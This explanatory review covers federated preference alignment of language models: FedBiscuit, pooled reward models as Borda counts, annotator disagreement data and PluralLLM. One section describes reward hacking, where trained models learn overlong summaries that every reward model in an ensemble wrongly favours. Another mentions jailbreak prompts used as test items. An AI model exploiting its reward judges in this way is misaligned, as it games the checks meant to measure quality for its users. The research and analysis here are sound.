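For question answering, Wu and colleagues used SHP, a set of Reddit questions in 18 subject areas. The answer with more likes counts as the preferred one. They divided about 261,000 comparisons among 200 clients, giving each client its own mixture of subjects. Ten clients took part in each round. GPT-4-turbo judged the final answers.

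Here both selector methods gained a few points or less, far below the 19 points FedBis gained on summaries. That larger gain shouldn't be taken as typical.

The clients in this experiment differ mainly in domain. Each client's data reflects the preferences of Reddit's voters, not one person's tastes, and no two clients hold the same question. Conventions may vary between forums (a legal forum and a cooking forum probably reward different styles), but the prompt usually shows which kind of question it is, so one selector can learn both. The experiment therefore can't show whether clustering helps clients who would choose opposite answers to the same question.

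The published samples suggest that the selector methods changed the form of the answers more than their accuracy. When asked for a tahini recipe, the FedBiscuit model produced a list of ingredients and numbered steps, but the ingredients included honey and lemon juice. Tahini is normally just ground sesame, sometimes with oil. The raw model's shorter answer, to soak sesame seeds and grind them, is closer to how tahini is made.

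### Reward hacking and the value of several judges

Reward hacking normally means exploiting a judge's mistakes, but Wu and colleagues also use the term for a decline in the judge itself. In the early version, they had each selector pick the best of several summaries and had Auto-J rate its choices. As training went on, the ratings rose and then fell for both FedBis and the centrally trained selector, which looks much like ordinary overfitting. FedBiscuit's ratings were still rising after 500 rounds.

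Several selectors should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three selectors is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single selector.

In early results, FedBis agreed with the labellers' choices 70.44% of the time and FedBiscuit 70.52%. The small difference suggests that FedBiscuit's selectors tend to make the same errors. This isn't conclusive, because each of them had less training than the FedBis selector, and some of the labellers' choices may be impossible to predict.

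Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem as an effective number of judges. If $J$ judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$ on average, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent ones, and five are worth 1.19. The formula applies to averaged scores, so it's only a rough guide to votes. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that they all share. Finding it takes some outside measure of quality.

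FedBiscuit's selectors probably share many errors, because they are adapters on the same base model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which Wu and colleagues cite in support of using several judges, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. Groups of five reward models made from different pretrained models were harder to exploit than groups of five made from the same one, and both were better than a single reward model. But some failures occurred with every group. On the same Reddit summarisation data that Wu and colleagues used, the language model being trained learned to write overlong summaries because all the reward models gave them high scores.

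FedBiscuit has a source of variety that these groups lacked, because each selector is trained on different people's choices. It's unclear how much this makes up for a shared base model, and even unrelated base models may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average of four judges from different model families as the reward, and training still collapsed late, as it did with a single judge.

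Slower training could also explain why FedBiscuit's ratings hadn't yet fallen after 500 rounds. Each of its selectors was trained about a third as often as FedBis's selector. The early version's formula for combining the clients' adapters would slow training further, because it moves a selector towards those adapters only in proportion to the clients' share of all the data. If two average clients out of 53 take part, the selector moves about 4% of the way, whereas FedBis replaces its selector with the clients' average. If the code follows the printed formula, which it may not, FedBiscuit's selectors hardly changed after the warm-up, and a longer run might show the same decline.

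Both methods also have a safeguard that doesn't depend on the number of judges. The server's model generates all its answers before DPO begins, so it can't learn by trial and error which new answers the selector will accept. The model can still learn any bias in the labels.

The two reasons for having several selectors also conflict. If the aim is to correct mistakes, a selector that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong, and it makes sense for a majority vote to overrule it. But if each selector represents a different group of clients, overruling one may discard information the server needs.

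### Nobody measured satisfaction by cluster

A single automatic judge scored each task, Auto-J for the summaries and GPT-4-turbo for the answers. The win rates therefore measure how well the final model suits that judge, and can't show whether one cluster of clients gained at another's expense. Wu and colleagues don't report results by cluster. They could have held back some of each client's preference pairs, measured how often the final model favoured the answer the client chose, and averaged within each cluster.

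The closest substitute comes from Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, who used FedBiscuit as a baseline. Some of their clients held only comparisons for helpfulness and the others only comparisons for harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, separately for each goal. With ten clients and a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, FedBiscuit's win rates depended on how many clients wanted each:

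| Clients with helpfulness data (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.15 | 78.21 |
| 30 | 45.34 | 75.52 |
| 50 | 48.85 | 75.12 |
| 70 | 49.12 | 72.13 |
| 80 | 51.24 | 70.24 |

Each group did a little better as its share of clients grew. When at most half of the clients were helpfulness clients, the shared model lost to the baseline on helpfulness more often than it won. FedBiscuit had almost no advantage over FedDPO, which scored 48.12% on helpfulness and 77.34% on harmlessness with equal groups. This is another sign that FedDPO's collapse on Gemma-2B was specific to that experiment.

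The minority in these runs lost ground gradually, whereas the three technical-answer clients lost every vote. This is probably because the helpfulness comparisons mostly concern ordinary requests and the harmlessness comparisons mostly concern dangerous ones. A selector can often satisfy both groups by learning to favour the fuller answer to a question about cooking and the refusal to a question about explosives.

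## Two groups with opposite preferences: a worked example

Two groups are harder to satisfy with one shared reward model when everyone compares the same two answers and the groups disagree about them. For example, suppose the phone users who asked how vaccines work all compare a plain answer, A, with a technical answer, B. Members of group 1 choose A 95% of the time, and members of group 2 choose B 95% of the time. All their choices train one reward model, which is then used to train one language model.

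### What one reward model learns

Let $q$ be group 1's share of all the choices. A choice picked at random favours A with probability

$$p = 0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

The reward model gets no information about who made each choice, so it can only fit $p$. If $m$ is its reward margin for A over B, its average loss on this pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which means $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The closed form behind DPO then gives the odds that the trained model writes A and not B:

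$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\cdot e^{m/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum, so FedDPO would end up there too if it fully minimised the average loss.

If each group trained its own model, the margin would be $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ in favour of its own answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would practically always get that answer. When equal groups train together, $p$ is 0.5 and the margin is zero, so the policy stays at its reference and neither group gains from its feedback. With a 75:25 split, $p$ is 0.725 and the margin is 0.97, which raises the odds of A by a factor of $e^{9.69}$, or about 16,000. The table assumes that the reference model writes A and B equally often.

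| Group 1's share of choices | Pooled probability of choosing A | Margin for A | How often the trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.509 | 0.04 | 41% |
| 55% | 0.545 | 0.18 | 14% |
| 60% | 0.590 | 0.36 | 2.6% |
| 75% | 0.725 | 0.97 | 0.006% |

An even split therefore serves neither group, and even a moderate imbalance serves almost only the majority. The effect is this steep because $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 1$ and a 75:25 split, the model would write B 27.5% of the time, matching the pooled choices. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that policy training can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in what the model writes. The 0.006% figure is a limit rather than a forecast, because real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

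These are also shares of choices, not of people. If the two groups are the same size but members of group 1 make three times as many choices, FedAvg produces the 75:25 result because it weights each client by its number of examples.

### The MaxMin-RLHF argument

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) generalize this reasoning to argue that one reward can't represent diverse preferences. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share. This average is further from a group's own probabilities when the group is more distinctive or has a smaller share. In the 75:25 example, the learned probability is off by 0.675 for the minority and by 0.225 for the majority. Since the policy follows the reward, it also serves each group less well than a policy trained for that group alone could.

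Their theorem puts a lower bound on this shortfall, measured as the loss in group $u$'s own penalised reward compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its choices are. The constants $\lambda$ and $D$ describe the features the reward depends on, and $L$ describes how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are.

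The last step of the proof drops a square. The line before it contains the squared distance between two sets of reward parameters, so the final factor should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller because neither term exceeds 1. The basic claim doesn't depend on this, since no single margin can be both 2.94 and −2.94.

However, the theorem compares a shared policy with separate policies, not with a better shared policy. If A and B are the only answers, a single policy can give one group more of what it wants only by giving the other less. Maximising the worse-off group's reward, as Chakraborty and colleagues propose, would give a 50:50 split, the same split that equal groups started with.

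Their experiments involve milder conflicts. In one, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) learned to write film reviews from pooled preferences, 80% of them for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. It wrote positive reviews and ignored length. Their own method produced reviews that were both positive and short, which satisfied both groups in a way that training on the pooled reward had not.

In the other, GPT-4 played users who wanted answers either for a primary-school pupil or for a PhD student. A single reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2, then had to predict their choices:

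| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

The minority's accuracy fell below chance once the other group was twice as large, as the theory predicts. In the first row, the two groups' average accuracy was 68.6%, so they either agreed on many pairs or judged different ones. If they had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, each prediction would have been right for exactly one group, and the average could not have exceeded 50%.

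### An answer that both groups like

Suppose the model can also write answer C, a plain explanation with a technical note at the end. Group 1 values A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0, while group 2 values B at 1, C at 0.8 and A at 0. If the groups are the same size, C has an average value of 0.8 and A and B each average 0.5, so a model that always wrote C would serve both groups well.

If people choose without error, this can't be inferred from the training data. Group 1 always picks A over C and group 2 always picks C over A, so A and C tie. A and B tie in the same way, as do B and C. All the margins are therefore zero, and the policy stays at its reference.

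The result changes if people choose noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model with these values as rewards. Group 1 then picks C over A 45% of the time, because it values A only 0.2 more than C. Group 2 picks C over A 69% of the time, because it values C 0.8 more than A. Overall, C beats A 57% of the time, and by symmetry it beats B equally often. The reward model learns a margin of 0.28 for C over either alternative, close to the true average difference of 0.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote each answer a third of the time would end up writing C 89% of the time.

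A single choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Over many choices, mild preferences partly cancel out because people often choose against them, while strong preferences show up almost every time. How often people make these mistakes therefore indicates how strong a preference is, but this information disappears when mistakes are too rare. If the values above are multiplied by 20, people hardly ever choose against a clear preference, and C beats A only 51% of the time.

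This depends on people's errors reflecting how much they care. A careless user with strong views produces the same data as a careful user with mild ones. Each group also has a reason to exaggerate. If group 1 always picks A over C but otherwise chooses as before, A becomes the highest-scoring answer. If group 2 also does this for B, the model almost never writes C, and both groups end up with an average of 0.5 instead of nearly 0.8.

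### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this kind of training implements a voting rule called Borda count. The learned reward ranks answers by the probability that a random person prefers each one to a random alternative from the data.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest loss, each answer $y$ satisfies

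$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random alternative. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$ in the same way for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the same ranking.

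A Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable, which is why C wins. But it can also favour an answer that is merely inoffensive. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another third at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, 1 compared with 1.33, yet they come first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on these comparisons would raise medium summaries from 33% to only 36% of the policy's output, while training on the true averages would reduce them to less than 2%.

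The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of the paper's examples, raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the top two, although nobody's preferences have changed. With real answers to a Pew survey question about buying an electric car, a modest change in how often each option appeared also changed which option ranked first. A phone app's choice of which answers to show can therefore determine which group's preferred answer ranks higher.

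### How much the average user can lose

The logistic function flattens out, so beyond some point a stronger preference has no effect on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an answer. Suppose the other 30% lose 10. The answer wins 51% of comparisons and gets a positive reward, although its average value is −2.3, and it would still win if the minority lost 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case, a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Leaving out the grants helps the majority slightly but could keep a poorer student from going to college.

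Aouad and colleagues write that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most, but their formula implies only that these people's influence stops growing. They propose a loss that counts only how often the reward model disagrees with people's choices. This loss recovers the order of average values if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Their 70:30 example isn't symmetric, so the loss would still favour the majority's answer there.

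Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by what they call distortion, the highest average value that any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a number $s$ says how consistently people choose (a preference worth the full 1 point wins with probability $\sigma(s)$). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

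$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With 95% consistency, $s$ is 2.94 and the bound is 1.64, so no method can guarantee more than 61% of the best average.

In a population like the one the proof uses, a tenth of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.07. The many weak preferences exactly offset the few strong ones, so every pair of answers ties at 50%. The special answer is worth 0.10 on average and the others about 0.06, but no one can tell from the data which answer is special.

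RLHF and DPO have a worse guarantee. Without a constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model, their distortion can approach $s$ for large $s$, about twice the minimum. With such a constraint, it can grow exponentially with $s$. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the language model hardly ever writes, because the reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the language model has to choose between. Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, and it achieves the minimum distortion in all these cases.

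These are worst cases, and a model with low distortion can still fail to serve some people. In the 75:25 example with only A and B, always writing A gives the highest possible average. The distortion is therefore 1, the best possible score, even though a quarter of the choices have no effect on what the model writes.

### When the model knows who is asking

In the derivation, both groups used the same prompt. If the prompt also includes "I'm a beginner" or "I work in immunology", the reward model receives two different inputs and can learn a margin of 2.94 for one and −2.94 for the other, so one network can serve both groups. The impossibility result therefore applies only to rewards that don't depend on who is asking.

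Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user who each value only their own answer. Every fixed mix of answers is worth 0.5 on average, while a policy that sees the user's type achieves 1. Their method learns one policy for many overlapping groups from one comparison per user. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on simulated choices. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. The result shows that even rough information about users can help, though choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing text.

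However, the information has to predict preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, the old worst-case bound still applies. For example, a profile may list someone's job as nurse without showing whether they like jokes. A model also shouldn't adapt to the user on some questions. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where truth or safety should come before individual preferences.

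In federated training, a client can add the profile to its own prompts on the device and leave the rest of FedDPO unchanged. This remedy probably takes the fewest resources, so developers should try it before training a separate model for each client.

### When most prompts cause no conflict

The two groups may also agree about nearly everything else. Suppose they disagree on 10% of prompts, and on the other 90% both choose the same answer 95% of the time. If the model treats each prompt separately, groups of equal size each get their preferred answer 95% of the time, up from 50% before training. With a 75:25 split, the majority almost always gets its preferred answer, and the minority gets its own 90% of the time. Both groups should therefore join, since the claim that a shared model serves nobody holds only for the contested prompts.

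Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar result on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They also tested their reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies.

| Training data | Correct on helpfulness pairs (%) | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6 | 52.4 |
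| Harmlessness only | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 25.1 |

The combined model lost only four points on ordinary requests. Most of its losses were on the jailbreaks, where the two goals conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. For one version, ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness at 66.2%.

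Preferences about style are a harder case. Someone who dislikes jokes or long answers will dislike them on almost every prompt, so the contested share could be close to 100%.

### What federation itself adds

The derivation does not depend on the data staying with the clients, so a company that collected every choice on one server and trained one reward model would get the same margins. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with four equal groups, pooled training predicted 50.45% of choices and FedAvg 50.40%, both at chance.

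Federation does change how the averaging happens. In an extreme case, the margin is the model's only parameter and every client trains to its own optimum before uploading. With a 75:25 split, the server's weighted average of 2.94 and −2.94 is 1.47, compared with 0.97 for pooled data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the minority's answer drops from one in 16,000 to about one in 2.5 million. This effect is called client drift, and here it favours the majority even more than pooling does.

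The same drift happens to give the right result for the compromise answer, C. The clients' own margins for C over A are −0.2 and 0.8, which average to 0.3, the true difference. But a client can estimate its margin only from many noisy choices. A client that has picked A over C all five times would push its margin for A over C up without limit.

Sampling adds some instability. If the server picks ten clients at random from a large, evenly split population, it gets five from each group in only about a quarter of the rounds. In the other rounds, the update leans towards the group with more clients, and the final model can depend on who took part last.

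The problem is also harder to detect from the server. A company that holds the data can look for similar pairs with opposite labels and ask the users what they had in mind. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the combined update. An update close to zero could mean that the clients find the two answers equally good or that they disagree completely.

Federated data come sorted by person. The bound from Gölz and colleagues assumes one comparison per user, and Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous choices can't reveal average values, but that knowing which two choices came from the same user allows a better approximation. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that platforms can struggle to get repeated comparisons from the same person. A phone with a few hundred of its owner's choices has plenty of comparisons,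 though rarely of the same two answers. Plain FedAvg doesn't use the fact that these choices came from one person, because it combines all the clients' updates into one model. To use it, clients have to either report scores that the server can weigh by group, as in Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) and *APPA*, or keep part of the model for themselves. Koo and colleagues emphasise that the second option is difficult because each client has few examples, often of only one kind of preference, which give it little information about how its own tastes differ from everyone else's.

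## How far real people disagree, and how experiments imitate it

In the worked example, two people from different groups would choose opposite answers about 90% of the time. Real annotators who compare the same two answers disagree far less often. Some of their disagreement doesn't reflect different tastes, because people misread answers, get tired or have no firm preference.

### How often annotators agree

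*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) introduced the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, on which Wu and colleagues tested FedBis. On one subset, the paid labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. The discussions may have corrected mistakes or led people to set aside their own preferences.

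*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the five workers who labelled the most TL;DR comparisons. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of comparisons, and at least two did on 27%. If all five judged every comparison, they were unanimous on 51%, split four to one on 22% and split three to two on 27%, so two of them picked at random would disagree 25% of the time. The share of comparisons with any dissent grows with the number of judges, so it is a poor guide to how often two clients would conflict.

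People disagree about general chatbot answers too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Excluding pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators chose different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

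The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth, and more detailed prompts might settle those disagreements. The phone users' disagreement over plain and technical explanations falls under "complexity", which was a factor in 10% of disputed pairs in each dataset, or only about 4% of all pairs in MultiPref and 2% in HelpSteer2.

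Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and their analysis doesn't test whether an annotator would make the same choice again.

### Noise and stable disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other fixable errors, and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. The most direct way to tell noise from signal is to ask the same person the same question twice.

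Suppose that everyone who sees a pair again repeats their earlier choice with probability $r$. If people make mistakes independently and equally often, two people with the same underlying preference also agree with probability $r$, and two people with opposite preferences agree with probability $1-r$. If two people truly differ on a share $d$ of comparisons, their observed agreement $a$ is

$$a = r(1-d) + (1-r)d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{r-a}{2r-1}$$

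For the 75% agreement among the five TL;DR workers, this gives:

| How often a person repeats a choice | Comparisons on which two people truly differ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 75% | 0% |

The disagreement could therefore be all real or all noise. Dong and colleagues had no figure for how consistent the TL;DR workers were, but they doubt that people's consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

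*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. It found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same. One person saw a routine reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

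They attributed 25 of those 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to judgments people made up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions can't be assumed to hold for all ratings. A 15-point swing also doesn't necessarily change which of two answers a person chooses.

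Noise in people's ratings doesn't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of this. Still, a phone user's few careless choices could be biased in one direction, and a personalised model would learn that bias as a preference.

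### PRISM and differences between countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts, and for some conversations the researchers asked them to raise something controversial or important to them. Up to four different models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated their answers.

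The models' ranking varied by participants' region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. No model was the first choice of most Americans. Even the most popular one won only 45% of the time against three others, compared with 25% expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence of preference conflict than it looks. The most popular model would lose often even among people with identical tastes, if different models were best at different questions. People from different regions also asked about different things, and rankings from random samples of only 100 participants varied a lot. Better evidence comes from cases where several people happened to ask the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. Kirk and colleagues found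 that differences in preference persisted in such cases.

People disagree much less about a language model's basic qualities. Before the conversations, participants rated how important different qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Matching the user's values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely above and below that.

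*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled design, in which people chose among the same answers. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each, including two from opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional and secular. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a client that represents a whole country would contain much of the conflict. The most common position was near the middle, so the population doesn't look like two opposed camps.

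The same study suggests that ordinary preference data understate conflict. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over 21 models, included an answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers reflecting diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown, so two people with different values may both settle for the same secular one. The agreement rate therefore depends on the answers as well as on the people.

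### What federated experiments use instead

Researchers who simulate clients with different preferences have mostly used these stand-ins:

| Data | Clients | Do they choose opposite answers to the same prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR, split by worker | Real labellers | Sometimes |
| SHP, split by topic | Mixtures of Reddit subject areas | No, they share no questions |
| HH-RLHF, split by goal | Helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only clients | No, they judge different pairs |
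| Opinion surveys | Countries or demographic groups | Groups choose each option at different rates |
| Synthetic styles | Simulated users with fixed tastes | They would, by rule, but probably never see the same prompt |

The TL;DR dataset comes closest to real disagreement, but its researchers steered the labellers towards agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in an earlier project, labellers choosing among four answers agreed with the researchers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The TL;DR team therefore gave its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. A phone company's users would get neither, so they would probably disagree more.

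The SHP split tests only domain differences. In the HH-RLHF split used by Koo and colleagues, the helpfulness and harmlessness clients have no pairs in common, so no helpfulness client ever picks a dangerous answer that a harmlessness client has rejected, although this split looks more like a clash of values. The two goals also seem closer to unrelated than to opposite. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model trained only on harmlessness performed at chance on helpfulness pairs, whereas a model with opposite preferences would have been wrong on nearly all of them.

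The public version of HH-RLHF can't show how often annotators disagreed, because it has one annotator per prompt and doesn't identify who made each choice. *MixDPO* (2026) uses the dataset as an example of relatively uniform preferences, whereas the experiments by Koo and colleagues use it as an example of relatively varied ones.

Opinion surveys put the same question to every group. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), each client is a group of users, and the task is to predict the group's preferences among answers to a question. However, groups whose majorities disagree may still overlap a great deal. If 60% of one country and 40% of another choose "yes", two people from different countries disagree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from the same country. Dong and colleagues object that multiple-choice surveys don't resemble the way people use chatbots.

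Synthetic styles are at the other extreme. For their main dataset, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. Half of the pairs contrast an elementary explanation with a PhD-level one, and the rest contrast a humorous answer with a serious one. Each of the 40 simulated clients has a fixed preference in both contrasts. Each client has 650 prompts per contrast, which across all 40 adds up to exactly the 26,000 available, so the clients probably share none.

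If the four groups are equal in size, two random clients would agree about half the time, compared with 75% for the TL;DR workers. The clients also never make mistakes or change their minds, and none has tastes in the middle, where the five-country survey found the most people.

### How the split can decide the result

Suppose two equally large groups of people agree on 80% of comparisons and choose opposite answers on the other 20%. Nobody makes mistakes, and every client has plenty of data. The table shows the share of a client's choices that the best possible model could predict.

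| Data given to each client | One shared model | A separate model for each client |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everyone's choices | 90% | 90% |
| One person's choices | 90% | 100% |
| One person's choices, contested comparisons only | 50% | 100% |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row. With a random split, each client holds choices from both groups, so a separate model for each client has no distinct preferences to learn and will do worse in practice because it trains on less data. When the data is split by person, separate models score up to 10 points higher than a shared model. If the researchers keep only the contested comparisons, the shared model does no better than chance and the advantage of separate models grows to 50 points.

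Results from synthetic styles are therefore weak evidence of how often a real client would need its own model, but they are useful for checking whether a method can separate opposite preferences at all. Dong and colleagues found gaps of up to 36% between personalisation methods when users strongly disagreed, and warn that personalisation may bring almost no benefit on some datasets.

A more realistic test would split data by person and have many people judge the same pairs. The survey team's dataset, Community Alignment, would allow this. It has 3,603 annotators, who made a median of 67 comparisons each, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could use these shared prompts to measure how often clients conflict, and train on each person's other choices.

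### Preferences that really stay private

The federated preference experiments by Ye, Wu, Kim, Koo and their colleagues are all simulations on public data. The 747 users in *FedLLM-Bench* were real, but their conversations came from a public release. Geng and colleagues ran federated training on real phones, though with public test questions rather than the phone owners' preferences.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) follows the same pattern, testing its method on those 747 users' data and on UltraFeedback, with only 20 local examples per client. The clients weight goals such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness differently. This is a milder conflict than fixed opposite styles, because an answer that is better on every goal suits everyone.

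Public data probably also leave out many of the questions for which people would want federated training. Someone who asks a model on their phone about a rash or a divorce is unlikely to ask the same thing on a website that publishes the conversation. People may disagree either more or less about what makes a good answer to such questions than they do about the questions in public data.

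## PluralLLM, APPA and MoR: combining scores from groups that disagree

In several designs, clients influence a shared model without training it. The server generates answers with the model and sends them to the clients. Each client scores the answers by its own standards and returns only the scores. The server combines the scores for each answer into one reward, uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, then sends out a new batch.

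*FedGRPO* (2026) works this way, and its server also selects clients by competence. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) suggests a very lightweight version, in which a language model at the server drafts a reward function or a scoring rubric and the clients score the draft.

With separate scores, the server can see who disagrees with whom, which FedAvg hides. This reduces privacy somewhat, because a server that chooses the answers to be scored can work out a client's opinion on almost any subject from the client's scores. That is harmless if the client is a country with published survey results, but it might not be if the client is a single phone user.

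### PluralLLM: predicting a group's answers

To score answers automatically, each client needs a model of what its members think. Srewa and colleagues built PluralLLM for this purpose. Its clients are groups of people, and its data come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which record the share of each group that chose each answer to a multiple-choice question.

Alpaca-7B turns every question and answer into a vector $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the share of the group that chose the answer. A small network then reads $m$ of these pairs as examples and predicts the rest. Its loss is

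$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m},\, x_i\big)$$

Each group trains the network on its own data, and FedAvg combines the results into one predictor that all groups share. The examples in its input indicate which group's answers it should predict, so a new group can use it without training by supplying a few of its own answers. Srewa and colleagues tested this on the 40% of groups they had kept out of training.

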